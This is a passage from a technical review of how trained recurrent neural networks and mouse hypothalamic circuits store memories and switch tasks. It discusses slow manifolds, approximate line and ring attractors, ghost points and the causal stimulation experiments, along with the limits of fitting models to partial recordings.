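Driscoll and colleagues trained three networks for each of 48 combinations of architecture, activation function, starting weights and other settings. The same groups of related task phases appeared across these networks, and more clearly than in untrained ones, but only some of the trained networks had separate units for each group.

Networks whose units could not have negative activity had distinct clusters of units, while networks with tanh units, which range from −1 to 1, did not. Geometry explains part of this difference. A network can keep two computations from interfering by placing them in directions at right angles to each other. If all activities are zero or positive, two such directions can't share an active unit, because that unit would add a positive term to their dot product. If activities can be negative, two directions can share units and still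 be at right angles, as (1, 1) and (1, −1) are. Driscoll and colleagues found similar groups of task phases in the tanh networks, but silencing single units in those networks would not isolate a motif.

Other work has found larger effects of the activation function. *Single-unit activations confer inductive biases for emergent circuit solutions to cognitive tasks* reports that the choice of function changes the arrangement of fixed points and how networks respond to inputs unlike those in training. In *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks* (2021), some tanh networks solved a task with limit cycles, but networks with rectified units never did. So networks may reuse motifs regardless of their activation function, even though the motifs themselves depend on it.

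The frequency of each task matters too. In two of the 15 tasks, the network receives two stimuli and has to ignore one. Driscoll and colleagues had to present these tasks five times as often as the others, because otherwise the network could combine both stimuli and still reach about 75 percent accuracy.

*Disentangling Computation in Multi-Task Neural Networks with the Green's Operator* (Hazelden, 2026) looks for shared motifs without using fixed points. It multiplies the Jacobians along a trajectory to calculate how a small displacement at any moment would affect all later states, then compares these effects between task phases. The similarity of the effects identifies phases known to share a motif with a score of 0.92, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Driscoll and colleagues' measure of variance scores 0.94. Shuffling the task labels while preserving the phases still gives 0.81, which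 means that much of the 0.92 reflects the timing of the phases.

The calculation adds information about memory, showing that long-lasting effects accounted for 35 percent of the total in MemoryPro and 1.7 percent in ReactPro after training, compared with about 0.05 percent in both before training. It also shows that displacements in the two category tasks could grow and shrink by nearly the same amounts but in quite different directions, so similar local stability does not guarantee a shared motif. The overall organization also varied between networks, although the motifs for storing a direction and integrating stimuli were among the most consistent.

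### A signal that rescales the connections

A rule input changes the flow field by pushing on the units, while the weights between them stay the same. Costacurta, Bhandarkar and colleagues (2024), in *Structured flexibility in recurrent neural networks via neuromodulation*, let the network change the effective weights during a trial. Their neuromodulated RNN takes its name from chemicals such as dopamine, which can alter the strength of connections in a brain. A small, slow subnetwork produces signals s₁, …, s_K between 0 and 1, and these rescale the recurrent weights of a larger subnetwork that generates the output:

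W(t) = s₁(t)ℓ₁r₁ᵀ + … + s_K(t)ℓ_K r_Kᵀ

Each term ℓₖrₖᵀ is a rank-one matrix like those in the low-rank networks described earlier. The effect of the signals is easiest to see if the units are linear, there is no input, ℓₖ = rₖ, and these vectors have length 1 and are at right angles. The activity wₖ along pattern k then follows

τ dwₖ/dt = −(1 − sₖ)wₖ

When the signal is constant, this activity decays with time constant τ/(1 − sₖ). If τ is 10, the time constant is 10 when sₖ = 0, 100 when sₖ = 0.9, and infinite when sₖ = 1. The signal can therefore turn a pattern that fades quickly into a lasting memory, much as the gates of an LSTM do.

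Costacurta and colleagues trained the network on DelayPro, DelayAnti and MemoryPro, giving the task cue only to the small subnetwork. They then froze the larger subnetwork and trained the small one on MemoryAnti. The network learned the new task more consistently than an ordinary low-rank network whose input weights they retrained, even though the ordinary network had more adjustable weights at this stage. In a separate timing task, holding one of the signals at its initial value prevented the network from adjusting its output to the interval it had measured, which supports the claim that the signals control the dynamics.

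In the memory tasks, the activity spread out into a ring while the stimulus was on, then decayed toward the center during the memory phase, though its angle still indicated the direction. The network therefore did not solve these tasks with a fixed ring. The larger subnetwork's flow field can change during a phase with constant input, because the modulating signals are still changing. The two subnetworks together have a single flow field for each input, so a search for fixed points would have to cover both.

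### Four rhythms under the same input

*Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* studies networks of 100 units that had to switch their average activity between four rhythms: theta (4 to 7 cycles per second), alpha (8 to 13), beta (14 to 29) and gamma (30 to 50). A 0.1-second pulse indicated the rhythm, which the network had to maintain for the next 4.4 seconds with no input. All four rhythms therefore belong to the same flow field, and the pulse moves the state from one to another. Interpolating between task inputs would not reveal how the rhythms differ.

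The researchers analyzed 20 networks and found three mechanisms. One mechanism changes which units oscillate. Many units take part in theta oscillations, but a few fast units dominate beta and gamma. Freezing the fastest 10 percent of units at their average activity reduced median beta and gamma power to essentially zero, while freezing the slowest 10 percent left 79 percent of beta power and 96 percent of gamma power.

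In another mechanism, largely the same units oscillate in both rhythms, but the average activity of the whole network shifts between them. The researchers studied this in one network where beta and gamma shared most of their strongly oscillating units. Each rhythm had an unstable fixed point near its average state, with a single pair of unstable oscillating modes at 27.7 Hz for beta and 34.4 Hz for gamma. When the researchers kept the weights fixed and gradually changed the units' gains from their beta values to their gamma values, the frequency of the unstable mode moved continuously from the beta band to the gamma band. This resembles Driscoll and colleagues' interpolation but varies the operating point instead of the input.

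The third mechanism, cancellation, can't be detected from the output alone. When some networks switched from alpha to beta, individual units kept oscillating at alpha frequencies but went out of phase, so their contributions cancelled. In one network, the units' alpha amplitude almost doubled on average, yet alpha practically vanished from the output. By the researchers' criterion, 13 of the 20 networks used cancellation for this switch and seven suppressed the alpha oscillation in the units themselves. Training rewarded only the frequency content of the average activity, so both solutions were equally good, and someone analyzing a single network would have found only one of them.

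The silencing results also matter for interpreting Driscoll and colleagues' lesions. Removing slow units completely, instead of freezing them at their average, did weaken beta and gamma, because it disturbed the average activity that those rhythms require. The lesions set a cluster to zero, which likewise removes both its response to the stimulus and its average contribution. Unrelated tasks survived, which argues against a general disturbance, but freezing the clusters at their average would help show whether the deficits come from losing the response or the average contribution.

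### When nobody announces the task

Driscoll and colleagues supplied the rule input themselves, so they could both hold it constant and vary it. Some networks need such a cue less than others. *A neural circuit framework for economic choice* reports on 20 networks trained on five choice tasks.

After training in that study, the cue had become largely redundant for four of the tasks, which used overlapping activity. It remained critical for the fifth, in which the network had to remember options that appeared one after another.

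An agent that has to infer its task from events keeps its current guess in its internal state. Switching tasks then moves that state within a single flow field, and there may be no separate rule input for a researcher to vary. *Compositional meta-learning through probabilistic task inference* (2025) uses a model built for this inference. The model learns reusable modules and a gating network that captures how tasks combine them, and it solves a new task by inferring a suitable combination. The modules and gating are separate by design, so a researcher knows in advance where to look for each, whereas an ordinary recurrent agent that learns from experience doesn't have this separation.

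Tasks with constantly changing inputs, such as tracking or continuous movement, are also difficult to analyze because the fixed points may shift before the network's state gets near any of them. Driscoll and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis may describe such tasks poorly, and none of their 15 tasks required a limit cycle or a continuously changing input.

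## Remembering without true fixed points

The line and ring attractors in trained networks have all turned out to be approximate. An exact one depends on precisely tuned feedback, which almost any change to the weights upsets. Ságodi, Martín-Sánchez and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Continuous Attractor*, illustrate this with two units that inhibit each other. If w is the strength of the inhibition, the equations are

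x₁′ = −x₁ + max(0, 1 − wx₂)

x₂′ = −x₂ + max(0, 1 − wx₁)

When w = 1, every state with x₁ + x₂ = 1 in which neither unit is negative is a fixed point. The network can therefore store any number d between −1 and 1 as the difference x₁ − x₂. As long as both units receive positive input, subtracting the second equation from the first gives

d′ = −(1 − w)d

If w drops to 0.99, this becomes d′ = −0.01d, so d drifts toward zero and only one fixed point remains. If w rises to 1.01, d drifts away from zero, which leaves an attractor at each end of the line and a saddle in the middle.

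Yet the drift is slow. If time is in seconds and w is 0.99, a stored value is multiplied by e^(−0.01t) after t seconds. It loses about 1 percent in 1 second, almost 10 percent in 10 seconds, and 63 percent in 100 seconds. In an experiment with one-second trials, this network would be indistinguishable in practice from one with a perfect line attractor.

Rings break up in a similar way. Ságodi and colleagues made small random changes to the weights of a six-neuron model of how fruit flies track their heading. The ring collapsed to between 2 and 12 isolated fixed points, and the number depended on the direction of the change rather than its size.

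### What survives a change of weights

In the example with w = 0.99, the sum x₁ + x₂ settles about 200 times as fast as d does. The state still falls quickly onto a line and then creeps along it. Ságodi and colleagues use a theorem of Fenichel's to show that this happens in general, provided that:

- the continuous attractor is connected and bounded, like a ring or a line segment
- the equations are smooth enough (equations with a kink, like those above, have to meet extra conditions)
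- displacements off the attractor decay at a rate that stays well away from zero everywhere along it, a property that mathematicians call normal hyperbolicity
- the change to the flow field is small enough

A slow manifold then survives. It has the same shape as the old attractor, lies close to it and still attracts nearby states. The smaller the change, the slower the motion along the manifold. On a ring, the only possibilities are that attractors alternate with saddles or that the state circulates in a limit cycle. The theorem doesn't specify how small the change has to be.

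The result also works in reverse. If η is the highest speed anywhere on such a manifold, then a change of at most η to the flow field would turn the manifold into a true continuous attractor. The top speed therefore measures how far a network is from having one. It also limits how quickly the network forgets:

average of |x(t) − x(0)| ≤ t‖φ‖∞

Here the average is over all starting states on the manifold, φ is the flow along it, and ‖φ‖∞ is the top speed. The average distance a memory drifts is therefore at most the top speed multiplied by the elapsed time.

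In the example, d changes by at most 0.01 per second, so the average error after 1 second is at most 0.01. If all values of d are equally likely, the actual average is 0.005. After 100 seconds, the bound is 1 and the actual average is 0.32. After 1,000 seconds, the bound is 10, which is useless because no stored value can be off by more than about 1. The bound also doesn't include noise, which adds more error.

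Ságodi and colleagues give four conditions under which a memory of a graded value must lie close to a continuous attractor. The activity must correspond smoothly and almost one-to-one to the remembered value, the value can drift only at a limited speed, and the memory must withstand noise in the activity and small changes to the dynamics.

### Slow rings in trained networks

To test whether training produces such manifolds, Ságodi and colleagues trained vanilla RNNs, LSTMs and GRUs with 64 to 256 units on two tasks. One was to track a heading by adding up angular velocities, and the other was to remember a target's position on a circle and respond after a delay. All the solutions they examined contained a ring-shaped slow manifold. On most rings, attractors alternated with saddles, in numbers that varied widely between networks. Limit cycles were less common.

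Over the 256 steps of a training trial, the average error on the heading task stayed within the theoretical limit. On much longer runs, the error depended on the number of fixed points. If a ring has eight attractors 45 degrees apart, every remembered angle eventually drifts to the nearest one, so the error is at most 22.5 degrees and averages 11.25 degrees. Doubling the number of attractors would halve both figures, which fits the roughly inverse relationship that Ságodi and colleagues measured. With a limit cycle, the error can reach 180 degrees. Networks that performed equally well during training could therefore differ greatly on longer runs. The researchers trained all the networks with noise in their states, which favors attracting manifolds, so other training methods might not produce these manifolds as reliably.

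A network's architecture affects how finely a ring breaks up. Gu, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Divisive Normalization Shapes Low-Rank Slow Manifolds for Continuous Working Memory*, compared GRUs and LSTMs with a network that divides each unit's input by a pooled measure of activity, as many circuits in the cortex do. On the heading task, the GRUs and LSTMs mostly formed alternating attractors and saddles. The dividing network often had more saddles than attractors, and its top speed along the ring was lower. On the delayed-response task, most of its fixed points neither attracted nor repelled along the ring, so it came close to a true ring attractor. The GRUs and LSTMs failed to learn this task in these experiments, so the architectures can be compared only on the heading task.

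### Reducing the choice network to one variable

Marraffa, Krause and colleagues (2025), in *Data-Driven Reduced Modeling of Recurrent Neural Networks*, reach a similar view of the line attractor in the network that judges moving dots. They analyzed a 100-unit version of Mante and colleagues' network. With the sensory inputs off, the states it visits lie around a single stable fixed point, and decay toward that point is much slower along one eigenvector than along the others. If the network were linear, its state would fall onto a straight line along this slow eigenvector and then approach the fixed point. In the real network, the state falls onto a curve instead, called a spectral submanifold. The curve is tangent to the slow eigenvector at the fixed point and continues beyond the region where the linear approximation holds.

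States on this curve slow down as they approach the fixed point, so a search with a loose tolerance returns a row of slow points. In this interpretation, the row is the path to a single fixed point rather than a set of separate ones.

With the sensory inputs on, the curve contains an attractor for each choice and an unstable fixed point between them. A fifth-degree polynomial in one variable reproduces motion along the curve with an average error of about 3 percent. The input determines the choice by moving the unstable point, which enlarges the basin of the correct answer. For one weak input, the direct push along the curve was toward the wrong answer, but the state still settled at the correct one because it had started in that answer's basin.

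This seems to conflict with the selection vector, which explains choices by how far evidence pushes the state along the line, but the two calculations assume different inputs. Marraffa and colleagues hold the input constant, so it changes the flow field the whole time it is on. The selection vector predicts the lasting effect of a brief pulse. Real evidence in this task has a constant average and random fluctuations, so each calculation covers something the other omits.

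Marraffa and colleagues also reduced the memory ring in Driscoll and colleagues' 256-unit network. The ring consists of one attractor and one unstable fixed point, joined into a loop by two slow paths. Given enough time, nearly every remembered direction would end up at the attractor. The network can still do the task because it has to answer long before that happens.

### One task, several kinds of memory

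Some networks don't keep their memories at fixed points, even approximately. In *Slow manifolds in recurrent networks encode working memory efficiently and robustly*, Ghazizadeh and Ching (2021) trained 1,524 networks to compare two patterns separated by a delay. Their method corrected the networks only during the delay and at the end of the trial, which left more room for different solutions. To identify the mechanism, they stopped each trial at the end of the delay and let the network keep running without input.

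| What the state did after the delay | Networks | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Stayed at a fixed point that stored the memory | 703 | 46% |
| Moved to a fixed point that did not store the memory | 534 | 35% |
| Approached a limit cycle | 182 | 12% |
| Approached a fixed point or a limit cycle, depending on the pattern | 105 | 7% |

The 534 networks in the second row held the memory in their slow motion toward the fixed point. They remembered through delays up to twice as long as in training, but gradually forgot over longer ones. Networks that stored memories at fixed points still remembered after five times the normal delay, but even modest noise in the first pattern ruined their performance. The noise accumulated while the pattern was on and carried the state into the wrong basin. The attractor couldn't correct this error because it only protects a memory after the network has stored it.

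Before training, Ghazizadeh and Ching gave each network random feedback weights from its outputs. The size of these weights influenced which memory mechanism the network learned. Large weights favored memories at fixed points, and small ones favored slow drift and limit cycles.

Small details of the task also affect which mechanism a network learns. In *Dynamical phases of short-term memory mechanisms in RNNs*, Kurtkaya, Dinc and colleagues (2025) trained networks to stay silent for a set delay and then respond. Some networks passed through a stretch of slow points, while others followed a limit cycle. Their outputs were equivalent during the trial, but afterward the slow-point networks came to rest, whereas the limit-cycle networks repeated the sequence. Adding 30 milliseconds to the trial after the response favored limit cycles, as did high learning rates. One network first learned to use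 slow points, then switched to a limit cycle as training continued.

*Short term memory by transient oscillatory dynamics in recurrent neural networks* (2020) describes networks whose activity slows down near several slow points during the delay. This preserves the memory for long enough, but the activity eventually converges to a limit cycle.

### Ghosts and sudden learning

Networks trained on memory tasks often make little progress for a long time and then improve suddenly. Dinc, Cirakman and colleagues (2025), in *Ghost mechanism*, explain one form of this with ghosts, the slow spots that a search can mistake for fixed points. If displacements in all other directions decay, the motion near a ghost reduces to

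κ′ = r + κ²

where κ is the position along the slow direction and r sets the minimum speed. This equation has two fixed points when r is negative and none when r is positive. With a positive r, a state that starts at κ = 0 escapes after a time of π/(2√r). A network that has to stay silent for a time T and then respond therefore needs r = π²/(4T²), which is about 0.00025 if T is 100.

If r is 100 times too large, the network responds after a tenth of the required delay, so its output is wrong for 90 percent of the waiting period. At 10 times the right value, the output is wrong for 68 percent of that period, and at twice the right value, for 29 percent. The error therefore falls slowly at first, then quickly as training brings r close to its target. Because r stays positive throughout, no bifurcation occurs, and someone who looked only for new fixed points would miss the change that made the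 network succeed.

If training overshoots and r falls below a quarter of its target, the network stays silent for the whole trial. Small changes in r then make no difference to the output, so learning stops. In this model, the highest learning rate that prevents this is inversely proportional to the fourth power of the delay, so doubling the delay lowers it by a factor of 16.

Dinc and colleagues tested the theory on rank-one networks. In one that learned the task, a ghost appeared when the error dropped, while the number of fixed points stayed at one. Of 100 networks trained at a higher learning rate, 48 stopped learning. They recovered when the researchers made the output less sensitive to the state, which restored a usable gradient. The recovery supports the explanation of why learning stopped.

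Ghosts explain less in other settings. In a rank-two network that had to remember one of two cues, a bifurcation that created two attractors produced the first sudden improvement. Two ghosts appeared only with the next improvement. Networks with unrestricted weights combined ghosts with true fixed points and curved trajectories.

### Training a network away from the usual solution

On many standard tasks, ordinary training keeps producing the same solution. Pagan and colleagues got around this by calculating new input weights for trained networks. Qian and Pehlevan (2025), in *Discovering Alternative Solutions Beyond the Simplicity Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks*, changed the training itself. They trained a reference network in the usual way, then trained a second network on the same task with a penalty for resembling the reference:

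loss = task error + λS

S = 1 − min ‖XM − Y‖² / ‖Y‖²

X is the second network's activity and Y is the reference network's activity on the same trials. The minimum is over all matrices M, so S is the share of the reference network's activity that a linear formula can predict from the second network's activity. Qian and Pehlevan first removed the part of the activity that drives the output, because all networks that solve the task must share that part. They then trained a third network with penalties for resembling either of the other two.

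The direction of the prediction matters because, if the penalty were for predicting the new network from the reference, the new network could keep the old solution and still avoid the penalty by adding a large amount of irrelevant activity.

Qian and Pehlevan used three tasks: integrating one of two noisy inputs depending on context, storing three bits, and MemoryPro, in which the network must remember a direction. For comparison, they trained 40 ordinary networks on each task from different starting weights. On the integration task, all 40 learned the familiar line of approximate fixed points for each context. The penalized networks oscillated instead. Their fixed points were unstable, and the second network had none of the nearly neutral eigenvalues that normally let a network hold a running total. Its trajectories in the two contexts differed in shape rather than in location.

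On the three-bit task, the second network had no attractor at any of the eight output states. It had two groups of unstable points with oscillating modes, and saddles that appeared to connect them. The third network had a fixed point near each output state, but none was stable. Both networks still output the bits, with slight but noticeable errors. Each memory might correspond to its own stable oscillation, which a search for fixed points cannot detect, but the analysis does not establish this.

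On MemoryPro, the second network had no ring of fixed points, and its activity rotated during the memory phase. The direction in state space that encoded the remembered angle rotated with it. Qian and Pehlevan liken this to an earlier proposal that a memory could be the phase difference between two oscillations. If one oscillation has phase ωt + θ and the other ωt, both phases keep changing, but their difference stays at θ.

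This kind of memory can still drift. If the two frequencies differ by 0.01 radians per second, the stored angle changes by about 0.6 degrees every second. Ságodi and colleagues extend their theory to such systems, in which one part of the motion does not affect the output and a separate slow part stores the value.

The ordinary networks usually performed better under the conditions used in training. But the third network moderately outperformed them on the integration task when the inputs were very noisy. On MemoryPro, the second network did better than the ordinary networks on trials with high noise and a long memory phase, and worse on trials with a short memory phase. These differences show that the alternatives are not just the usual solution in another form.

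### How much networks have in common

*Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* seems to suggest the opposite. It covers 2,880 networks trained on each of three tasks, with four architectures and two activation functions. When their activity was compared, ignoring differences that a linear transformation could remove, the networks grouped by architecture and activation function. By this measure, some untrained networks were closer to trained ones than trained networks with different activation functions were to each other.

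By contrast, the fixed points on the three-bit task were connected in very similar ways across architectures. The researchers represented each network as a graph, with fixed points as nodes and the probabilities of moving between them as links, which they estimated by starting the network near each fixed point 100 times. On the integration task, all architectures had approximate line attractors, whose layout depended on the activation function but little on the architecture. The vanilla networks integrated with a single slow mode, while the gated ones used many.

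These findings are compatible with the alternative solutions, because training can tend to produce one kind of solution even when the task allows others. All 2,880 networks came from ordinary training, and Qian and Pehlevan's ordinary networks were also much alike. Thousands of similar networks are therefore only weak evidence that no other solution exists.

Some of the remaining disagreement comes from describing the dynamics at different levels. A ring with 8 attractors and a ring with 12 have different graphs, but both are slow rings that store an angle. The universality study could not detect this kind of variation on the three-bit task because it excluded the networks, less than 10 percent of the total, whose number of fixed points differed from the most common number.

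Neither point makes the oscillating three-bit networks equivalent to those with eight attractors or removes the differences Ghazizadeh and Ching found in how long memories last and how much noise they tolerate. Qian and Pehlevan analyzed only two penalized networks per task, so it is unclear how common the oscillating solutions are. They also did not displace the state to find out what holds the memory.

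Extending the delay can distinguish some of these mechanisms, because a memory held at an attractor persists, one held on a slow manifold fades, and a limit cycle may produce the response again. But animals rarely tolerate delays many times longer than those they trained on, and recording only a few of their neurons introduces further errors.

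## A line attractor for aggression in the mouse hypothalamus

Researchers can't read the weights of an animal's brain, so they infer its flow field from recordings of a small share of its neurons. Nair, Karigo and colleagues (2023) did this in *An approximate line attractor in the hypothalamus encodes an aggressive state*, using recordings from male mice during encounters with other mice.

The recordings came only from neurons with the estrogen receptor Esr1 in the ventrolateral part of the ventromedial hypothalamus. Activating these neurons with light makes a male mouse attack, and silencing them stops natural attacks. Yet very few of them are active specifically during an attack. Most respond throughout an encounter with a male, or throughout an encounter with a female. Either the few attack neurons drive the behavior, or the population controls it through a pattern of activity that isn't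 visible in single neurons.

### Fitting linear systems to the recordings

Head-mounted microscopes on six mice recorded calcium signals, which rise when a neuron fires. Encounters with a male intruder lasted about five minutes on average. One dataset has 306 neurons from three mice, about 100 per mouse.

Nair and colleagues fitted each mouse's recordings with a recurrent switching linear dynamical system. This is a latent dynamical model with two main equations:

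x(t) = A_k x(t−1) + b_k + noise

y(t) = Cx(t) + d + noise

Here y is the recorded activity, x holds a few latent variables, and k indicates which of several linear systems applies at that moment. The probability of switching to another system depends on x, so different parts of the state space can follow different linear rules. Sussillo and Barak calculated their linear systems from a network's Jacobians, but Nair and colleagues had to estimate A, b and C from the data. They also gave the model the distance between the mice and the recorded mouse's facing angle relative to the other, as a rough measure of sensory input. For each mouse, they chose the smallest model that captured 90 percent of the variance. These models had seven or eight latent variables and three or four linear systems.

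The eigenvalues of A give the time constants. At ten frames per second, an eigenvalue of 0.999 corresponds to a time constant of 100 seconds and 0.998 to 50 seconds, so a small error in the fit can halve or double the estimate. The five-minute recordings are also short for estimating a time constant of 100 seconds, since they are only three times as long.

### From sniffing to attack

Most attacks occurred while one particular linear system described the neural activity. That system applied for about 80 seconds at a time, while a bout of attacking lasted about 5 seconds, so it did not simply reflect the attack movements. One of its dimensions had an estimated time constant of over 100 seconds (the abstract gives a more conservative figure of over 50), much longer than that of any other dimension. About 20 percent of the neurons contributed to this dimension. In the flow field, the slowest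 points formed a line, and activity moved along it as the encounter went on.

Position along the slow dimension tracked how far the aggression had escalated. On a normalized scale, the average position was 0.30 during sniffing, 0.66 during dominance mounting (a mild form of aggression), and 0.82 during attack. A simple threshold on this position distinguished sniffing from attack with an F1 score of 0.89, where 1 means no errors, and mounting from attack with a score of 0.74. None of the other dimensions separated aggressive behavior from sniffing better than chance. However, position along the slow dimension could not distinguish an attack from the sniffing just before it, and it stayed high in the pauses between attacks. These two findings fit a signal for a lasting aggressive state better than a command for each bite.

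After the intruder left, activity stayed high and decayed over tens of seconds. In some sessions, the experimenters introduced a second male 30 to 60 seconds later. Its arrival pushed the state away from the line, but the state soon returned to nearly the same place. An attractor would produce this result. However, a new intruder brings its own sights and smells, so the experimenters did not control where they pushed the state.

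Nair and colleagues measured how line-like the dynamics were by dividing the longest time constant by the second longest and taking the base-2 logarithm of the ratio. All six mice scored above zero, but this means little by itself because the score can't be negative. The comparison with the medial preoptic area, another hypothalamic region, is more informative. Scores there were close to zero during both mating and fighting, and different neurons were active in sequence during mating. So the fitting method doesn't find a line attractor everywhere. But activity in the preoptic area changes quickly, so the comparison doesn't show whether the method would wrongly find a line attractor in a region where activity is slow for some other reason.

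Mice with longer time constants spent more of the encounter attacking (r² = 0.77, 14 mice). Slower dynamics might make a mouse more aggressive. Alternatively, a mouse that fights more may receive more of the stimulation that keeps the activity high, which could lengthen the fitted time constant.

Nair and colleagues call the attractor leaky because activity along it slowly decays, so it is another slow manifold rather than a true line of fixed points. They also note that a definitive test requires disturbing the neurons directly, and that without one they could not tell whether the dynamics arise in this region or elsewhere.

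### Stimulating five neurons at a time

The test required a microscope that could record many neurons while a laser activated a chosen few. The mouse's head has to be fixed in place for this, so it can't fight. In *Causal evidence of a line attractor encoding an affective state*, Vinograd, Nair and colleagues (2024) instead had the mouse watch two others fight. They had confirmed in freely moving mice that watching and fighting produce similar line attractors, with about 70 percent of the contributing neurons in common.

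The experiment had four steps:

1. Record the neurons of a head-fixed mouse while it watches a fight.
2. Remove the other mice and fit a two-dimensional switching model, which takes 15 to 20 minutes.
3. Pick five neurons with large weights on the slow dimension, or five with large weights on the fast one, that respond to the laser.
4. Stimulate these five for 2 seconds at a time, with 20 seconds between pulses, while the mouse sits in the dark.

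If the slow dimension is a line attractor, the effects of successive pulses to its neurons should add up. Pulses to the neurons of the fast dimension should push the state off the line, and the state should then return to where it was.

| Stimulated neurons | Mice | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Five on the slow dimension | 8 | Each of the first three pulses moved the state farther along the line, and activity was still above its starting level 20 seconds later |
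| Five on the fast dimension | 7 | The state left the line during the pulse, then returned close to its starting point |

Along the slow dimension, the significant differences in activity between the baseline and the intervals after the pulses had P values between 0.001 and 0.04. Along the fast dimension, activity did not differ significantly (P > 0.99), although one comparison of the state's overall distance from its starting point was significant (P = 0.04). When the researchers first moved the state along the line and then stimulated the fast neurons, the state returned to its new position rather than to the baseline. Stimulating randomly chosen neurons that belonged to neither dimension did not move the state along either one. Given the same pulses, the fitted model predicted the responses with an R² of about 0.85.

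These results are much stronger evidence than the original fit because the model was fit to data from one situation and correctly predicted what would happen in another. They also make it unlikely that the line merely reflects slowly changing sensory input, since the fight was over and the mouse was in the dark.

The pulses stopped adding up after the third. Vinograd and colleagues suggest that the line has a limited length, but the leak may also contribute. With a time constant of 50 seconds, 67 percent of a pulse's effect remains after 20 seconds. If equal pulses came every 20 seconds, the level measured just before the next pulse would rise by 0.67, then 0.45, 0.30 and 0.20 times the effect of one pulse. The leak alone would shrink these steps gradually rather than stop them abruptly.

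Persistent activity could also come from a property of the stimulated cells. To rule this out, the researchers excluded the targets and every neuron within 50 micrometers of them, where stray laser light might have had an effect. The remaining neurons of the slow dimension still accumulated the pulses. Stimulating a single slow neuron also raised activity in other slow neurons but had little effect on fast ones. In about 36 percent of the tested pairs of slow neurons, the influence was stronger than in any slow-to-fast pair.

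The strength of these influences predicted how slowly each mouse's activity had decayed while it watched the fight (r² = 0.87, 8 mice), but not how quickly that activity had risen (r² = 0.01). Connections between these neurons may therefore maintain the state, while input from outside the region pushes it up the line.

### Why slow transmission would help

Vinograd and colleagues simulated 1,000 spiking neurons to find out what kind of connections could sustain activity for so long. In the version with only excitatory connections, the network's time constant is

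τ_n = τ_s / |1 − λ|

where τ_s is how long the effect of a spike lasts at a synapse and λ is the largest eigenvalue of the weight matrix. To reach 100 seconds with ordinary synapses of 0.1 seconds, λ has to be 0.999. If it falls to 0.998, the time constant drops to 50 seconds. With slow chemical transmission of 20 seconds, λ only has to be 0.8, and lowering it by 0.001 changes the time constant by about half a second.

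In the simulations, only networks with slow transmission reached the observed range of about 50 to 200 seconds. With strong, fast inhibition added, they could do so at the measured connectivity of 36 percent. Neuropeptides could provide the slow transmission, and the researchers cite a separate finding from their group that both the attractor and the aggression depend on receptors for oxytocin or vasopressin. This suggests a way to avoid the fine-tuning that makes line attractors fragile in ordinary networks.

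Direct perturbation had also supported a line attractor in the habenula, a small brain region involved in reward. Sylwestrak, Jo and colleagues (2022), in *Cell-type-specific population dynamics of diverse reward computations*, fitted a model to habenula recordings from mice performing reward tasks. The model's dynamics were consistent with a line attractor that accumulates reward history, and perturbing the neurons with light further supported this. They targeted genetically defined types of neurons, whereas Vinograd and colleagues chose individual neurons by weight in their own fitted model.

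No experiment has yet tested whether position along the hypothalamic line controls aggression. Stimulating the five neurons did not visibly change the behavior of the head-fixed mice, which had no other mouse to attack. Earlier experiments showed that increasingly strong stimulation of the whole Esr1 population brings on sniffing, then mounting, then attack. This makes a causal role plausible, but that stimulation moves the state in many directions, not only along the line.

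### Long memories without an attractor

Qian, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues raised a more basic problem in *Partial observation can induce mechanistic mismatches in data-constrained models of neural dynamics* (NeurIPS 2024). They simulated circuits with known mechanisms, recorded a small fraction of the neurons, and fitted models to these recordings. Some of the fitted models had line attractors even though the simulated circuits did not.

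Their main comparison uses two circuits that both accumulate an input over time. One is a line attractor, with a single eigenvalue tuned to hold activity. The other is a feedforward chain, in which activity passes from one stage to the next and never returns. Each stage can be a pattern spread over many neurons, so the chain may not be visible in recordings of single cells.

A chain can remember for much longer than any of its parts. Suppose that it has 100 stages, each of which would lose its activity with a time constant of 0.1 seconds, and that a pulse arrives at the first stage. Each stage fades quickly, but by then it has excited the next. With s = t/0.1, the total activity is

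e^(−s)(1 + s + s²/2! + … + s⁹⁹/99!)

About 98 percent of the original total remains after 8 seconds, about half after 10 seconds and 3 percent after 12. The chain has no slow eigenvalue, and its only fixed point is the state with no activity, but for the first 8 seconds the total looks like a value held on a line attractor.

Suppose someone fits this total with a one-variable model, x(t+1) = λx(t). One variable can't form a chain, so the model can reproduce the persistence only with λ close to 1. The same happens with a few latent variables if the chain is long enough. The fit can be excellent even though the line attractor is an artifact of using a small model.

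Qian and colleagues recorded 5 percent of the neurons in each circuit and fitted linear models with five latent variables. Both models reproduced the recordings well, and both scored above 6 on Nair and colleagues' measure. A score above 6 means that the slowest mode appeared to last more than 64 times as long as the next, even in the circuit with no attractor.

The error depends on the type of circuit. Qian and colleagues proved that when connections are symmetric, recording only some of the neurons does not make the slowest time constant look longer than it is, and that the fit recovers a genuine line attractor if the attractor is close enough to perfect. When the circuit is a feedforward chain, a fitted model of fixed size comes closer to a line attractor as the chain gets longer. Fits to certain low-rank networks also produced false line and plane attractors when 5 percent of the neurons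 were recorded. In nonlinear networks, four fitting methods produced false attractors, including limit cycles, when 5 or 10 percent of the neurons were recorded.

Choosing the smallest adequate model makes the problem worse, because a smaller model has fewer dimensions in which to represent a chain. Nair and colleagues chose their models this way, and Vinograd and colleagues used only two latent variables. Nair and colleagues' rule would have selected at most two dimensions for the two simulated integrators.

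### How far the stimulation answers the objection

The laser experiments rule out some alternatives but not every chain. In a line attractor, the effect of a push along the line should last equally long wherever the push starts. In the 100-stage chain, activity lasts about 10 seconds after a pulse to the first stage and about 1 second after a pulse to the ninetieth. If an experimenter could stimulate one stage at a time, the two circuits would be easy to tell apart. But the five stimulated neurons might take part in many stages, including early ones, and activity would then travel down the chain and persist. Qian and colleagues mention the hypothalamus experiments but leave open how precisely targeted the stimulation has to be.

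A chain of fast synapses is an unlikely explanation here, because it would need about 1,000 stages of 0.1 seconds each to hold activity for 100 seconds. However, if transmission takes 20 seconds, as the simulations suggest, five stages would be enough. A single one-way connection would still have 37 percent of its effect after 20 seconds. Slow chemical transmission therefore makes a short chain more plausible, as well as making a line attractor easier to build.

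The dense influences between slow neurons and their correlation with the rate of decay both favor a recurrent circuit. Stimulating each neuron in a pair and recording the other would be a more direct test, since stimulating a late neuron in a chain should not excite an early one. Recording for longer after the last pulse would also help, because a leaky attractor loses the same fraction of its activity in every interval, whereas a chain holds most of its activity and then loses it fairly suddenly. Even a recurrent circuit might include other brain regions, because the stimulated neurons could excite neurons elsewhere that send signals back.

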